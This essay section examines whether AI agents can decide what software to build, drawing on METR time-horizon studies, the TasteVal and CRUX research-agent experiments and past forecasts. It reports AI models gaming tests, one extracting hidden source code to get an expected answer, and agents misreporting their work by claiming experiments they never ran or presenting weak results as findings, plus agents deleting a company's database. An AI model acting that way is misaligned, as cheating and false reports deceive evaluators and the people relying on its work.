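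## Whether deciding what to build can be automated too

Deciding what to build covers several activities, and agents already do some of them. Yet most arguments that developers will keep their jobs assume that people decide what the work should be while agents carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor's division of software work into deciding, executing and delivering is one example.

| Kind of decision | Example at the clinic | How to tell whether it was a good decision |
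|---|---|---|
| Choosing an algorithm | Whether to check every appointment each day or keep a list of reminders that are due | Run the program and measure it |
| Planning the work | Whether to collect missing phone numbers before writing the program | See whether the work gets finished, and at what cost |
| Judging which problem is worth solving | Whether to start with patients who forget or with those who can't get through by phone | Wait some months, then estimate what the alternative would have achieved |
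| Having the authority to want something | Whether idle doctors matter more than untreated patients | No test exists, because the answer depends on who is entitled to choose |

### Choosing an algorithm

Machines have made the most progress on algorithms, because a computer can usually check whether one method is better than another. One example is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. The textbook method needs about 1.07 billion multiplications for two grids that each have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to combine two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method ten times, to smaller and smaller blocks of the large grids, cuts the total to about 282 million. Mathematicians spent decades looking for faster methods, and AI systems have found several more since 2022, most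 recently in 2026.

Some systems find algorithms by large-scale trial and error. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews many, including AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, software scores each version automatically, and the search builds on the versions that do well.

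Somebody has to define what counts as better in such searches. Mathematicians settled that long ago for matrix multiplication. The clinic has only 200 appointments a day, so almost any method is fast enough, and the manager can let the agent choose. People who use Claude Code already let it make most decisions of this kind.

### Planning longer tasks

Long tasks require planning, so the length of the tasks that agents can complete gives some idea of how well they plan. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures this:

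1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's "time horizon".

The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

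chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

An agent with a horizon of 40 hours and a *b* of 1 would succeed on half of tasks that take a person 40 hours, 80 percent of 10-hour tasks, and 99 percent of 24-minute tasks. The 24-minute figure is only an extrapolation, since METR lacks enough very short tasks to measure 99 percent reliability.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it, which is usually much less. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

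In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times as long after a year. Growth used to be slower. In August 2025, the blog post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

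The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent across methods. But a consistent error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

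Agents also cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can score, and the people who set the times were new to the project. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks of this kind can make AI look either more or less capable than it is in use. Their research project, CRUX, instead gave an agent a realistic job, which was to build a breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's store. According to daily.dev, the agent did this almost without help, for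 about $1,000 and with two errors. The job took a good deal of planning, but people had chosen the goal.

Results from ordinary office work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. He calculated that the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. When he matched the comparison to the models each company used, the gap fell to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

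Naam converts scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, and critics have questioned whether that index is suitable. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But even if these problems made the gap ten times too large, agents would still manage much longer tasks on the benchmark than in the two companies' daily work.

### Choosing experiments

Planning also means deciding what to try next when nobody knows what will work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability in AI research, using a test designed so that coding skill wouldn't affect the result. The model under test, the "Researcher", receives a problem, such as improving the data used to train another model, and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the "Coder", which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the score. The Researcher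 then designs the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip, or after 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. They had the same Coder and the same limits, and no AI help designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

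The main measure is how much computing an expert and a model each need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The quality of the final result has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. One likely reason is that the last improvements in a run take the longest. If an expert spends the final 20 hours on a tiny gain, a model only slightly better overall might reach the same score in half the time.

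None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new ideas either, so this is weak evidence about whether people are more inventive. The best experts were better than the models at judging results. They first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

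Every task also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models, and the models' efficiency fell by about half. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and no experts worked under the same conditions. People had also chosen all the problems, which matters more to the question of who decides what to build.

### Finding a problem worth solving

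An agent could do part of this at the clinic as well. From the receptionist's survey, it could work out that forgetful patients account for about 11 of the 24 missed appointments a day and the busy phone line for six. It could then compare the cost of each remedy and recommend where to start. But somebody first had to realise that a survey was worth doing, and the most important problem might be one the survey didn't cover.

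Most of the evidence on this ability comes from research rather than software companies. Kirgis and colleagues, also part of CRUX, took the main questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for computing, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

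The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

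Choosing the question for an agent doesn't solve this. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good one would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, and none of the 135 met every condition, though that is a strict standard. An automated judge found honesty problems in 114 of them, such as claims about work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, so newer models may be improving on honesty.

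METR's November tests had similar results. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Judgement is hard to measure because experts disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77 percent of the time. A model that agrees with the experts may still be wrong about which project will succeed.

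### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. The quadrant in the title represents people who take seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects, and they think too few people do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes.

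A good reason to expect such a gap is that developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts. This is easier when software can check the answer, as a proof checker does in mathematics, and much harder when success takes months to show or people disagree about what counts as success.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The two rejected papers the essay cites show only that a gap existed in 2026. Naam's figures suggest growth, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. TasteVal's results don't show the gap growing. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, efficiency rose about eightfold on the four tasks with visible scoring and about ninefold when the scoring was hidden. However, hiding the score makes a task only slightly more open-ended, and two models can't establish a trend.

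### The authority to want something

Even a model with excellent judgement would not have the manager's authority. If it correctly predicted that she would rather leave doctors idle than patients untreated, the choice would still be hers, because the clinic's owners appointed her to make it and can dismiss her if she makes it badly. No benchmark could show that a machine has taken over this kind of decision, because the authority to make it comes from other people.

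People can give that authority away, though, sometimes without meaning to. If the manager approves every recommendation within ten seconds, she is formally in charge but the agent is making the choices. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable, and they think liability laws and industry-specific rules already do much to ensure this.

Some commentators reply that companies won't pay people to supervise agents if rivals manage without them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stories about agents deleting a company's database spread widely because such carelessness is unusual. This answer is only partly convincing, because many failures never make the news. If a clinic's appointment reminders failed to send and it looked as though patients had simply forgotten, nobody would report it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of data on poorly supervised agents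 in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps.

### Whether decisions can keep moving upward

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over more decisions. They argue that once companies can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage, so the value of human decisions "migrates upward" to harder ones. They see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

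The first part is plausible. If every clinic's agent can choose a good reminder schedule, no clinic gains much by having a person choose one. The history of programming also fits, since once programmers no longer had to choose machine instructions, they made larger decisions about design. But agents also give advice on which program to write, which compilers never did, so we can learn little from earlier tools about what happens when the machine can make the larger decisions too.

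Growing complexity creates more decisions, but machines may make some of them. People keep a steady share only if hard decisions multiply as fast as AI improves. As Cao points out, human capacity also stays fixed. If a decision becomes too complex for the manager to assess, she may have to rely on an AI system's advice.

There may also be much less work at the top. Suppose a company makes one decision about its aims, ten about products, 100 about design and 1,000 about code. If agents make all the decisions about design and code, people are left with 11 of 1,111, or about 1 percent. How much work that is depends on how long each decision takes:

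- If all decisions take equally long, the company would need about 100 times as many projects to keep the same people busy deciding.
- If each decision takes ten times as long as one at the level below, all four levels take the same total time. People keep half the work, and twice as many projects would be enough.

Even if people can always move up to higher-level decisions, the number of people making those decisions could fall. Nobody seems to have measured how much time real companies spend on decisions at each level.

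### Whether the remaining decisions need a programmer

Higher-level decisions may depend less on programming. A clinic choosing between appointment reminders and a second phone line mostly needs to understand its patients and budget. But other large decisions are still technical. A programmer is more likely to ask what would happen if the clinic's only messaging service failed, or whether an old booking system can be changed again without breaking.

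Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist knew enough physics to see that one of the calculations was physically invalid. They also think that connecting a finished program to other systems and keeping it running will still take software engineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the work to require a mix of software skills, AI skills and domain expertise, and they leave open whether today's software engineers will do it. In their essay with Bommasani, they criticise people who treat existing professions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. Keeping people accountable doesn't guarantee programmers a job either, because a society could require a named person to answer for the clinic's software and let that person be the manager.

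### How earlier forecasts turned out

How soon machines will make more of these decisions is uncertain, and forecasters have a mixed record even on easier questions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. When the six months ended that autumn, AI was writing 50 percent of Google's code, and the developers in Sonar's survey gave a lower figure. In April 2026 Snap's chief executive gave a figure of 65 percent, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

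In Amodei's defence, he didn't specify whose code he meant, and some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing any by 2026. But in May 2026, Claude's share of merged code across the whole company was still just over 80 percent. The forecast was wrong about software as a whole but roughly right about a few teams at leading AI companies, though they got there somewhat later than he predicted.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon have been both too high and too low. According to ryan_greenblatt, there had been reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast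 much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The horizon of a working week reported in November is at the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

Forecasts look less accurate when compared with daily work. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, implied task lengths more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google have reported from inside their companies.

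Amodei also said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually but gave no date.
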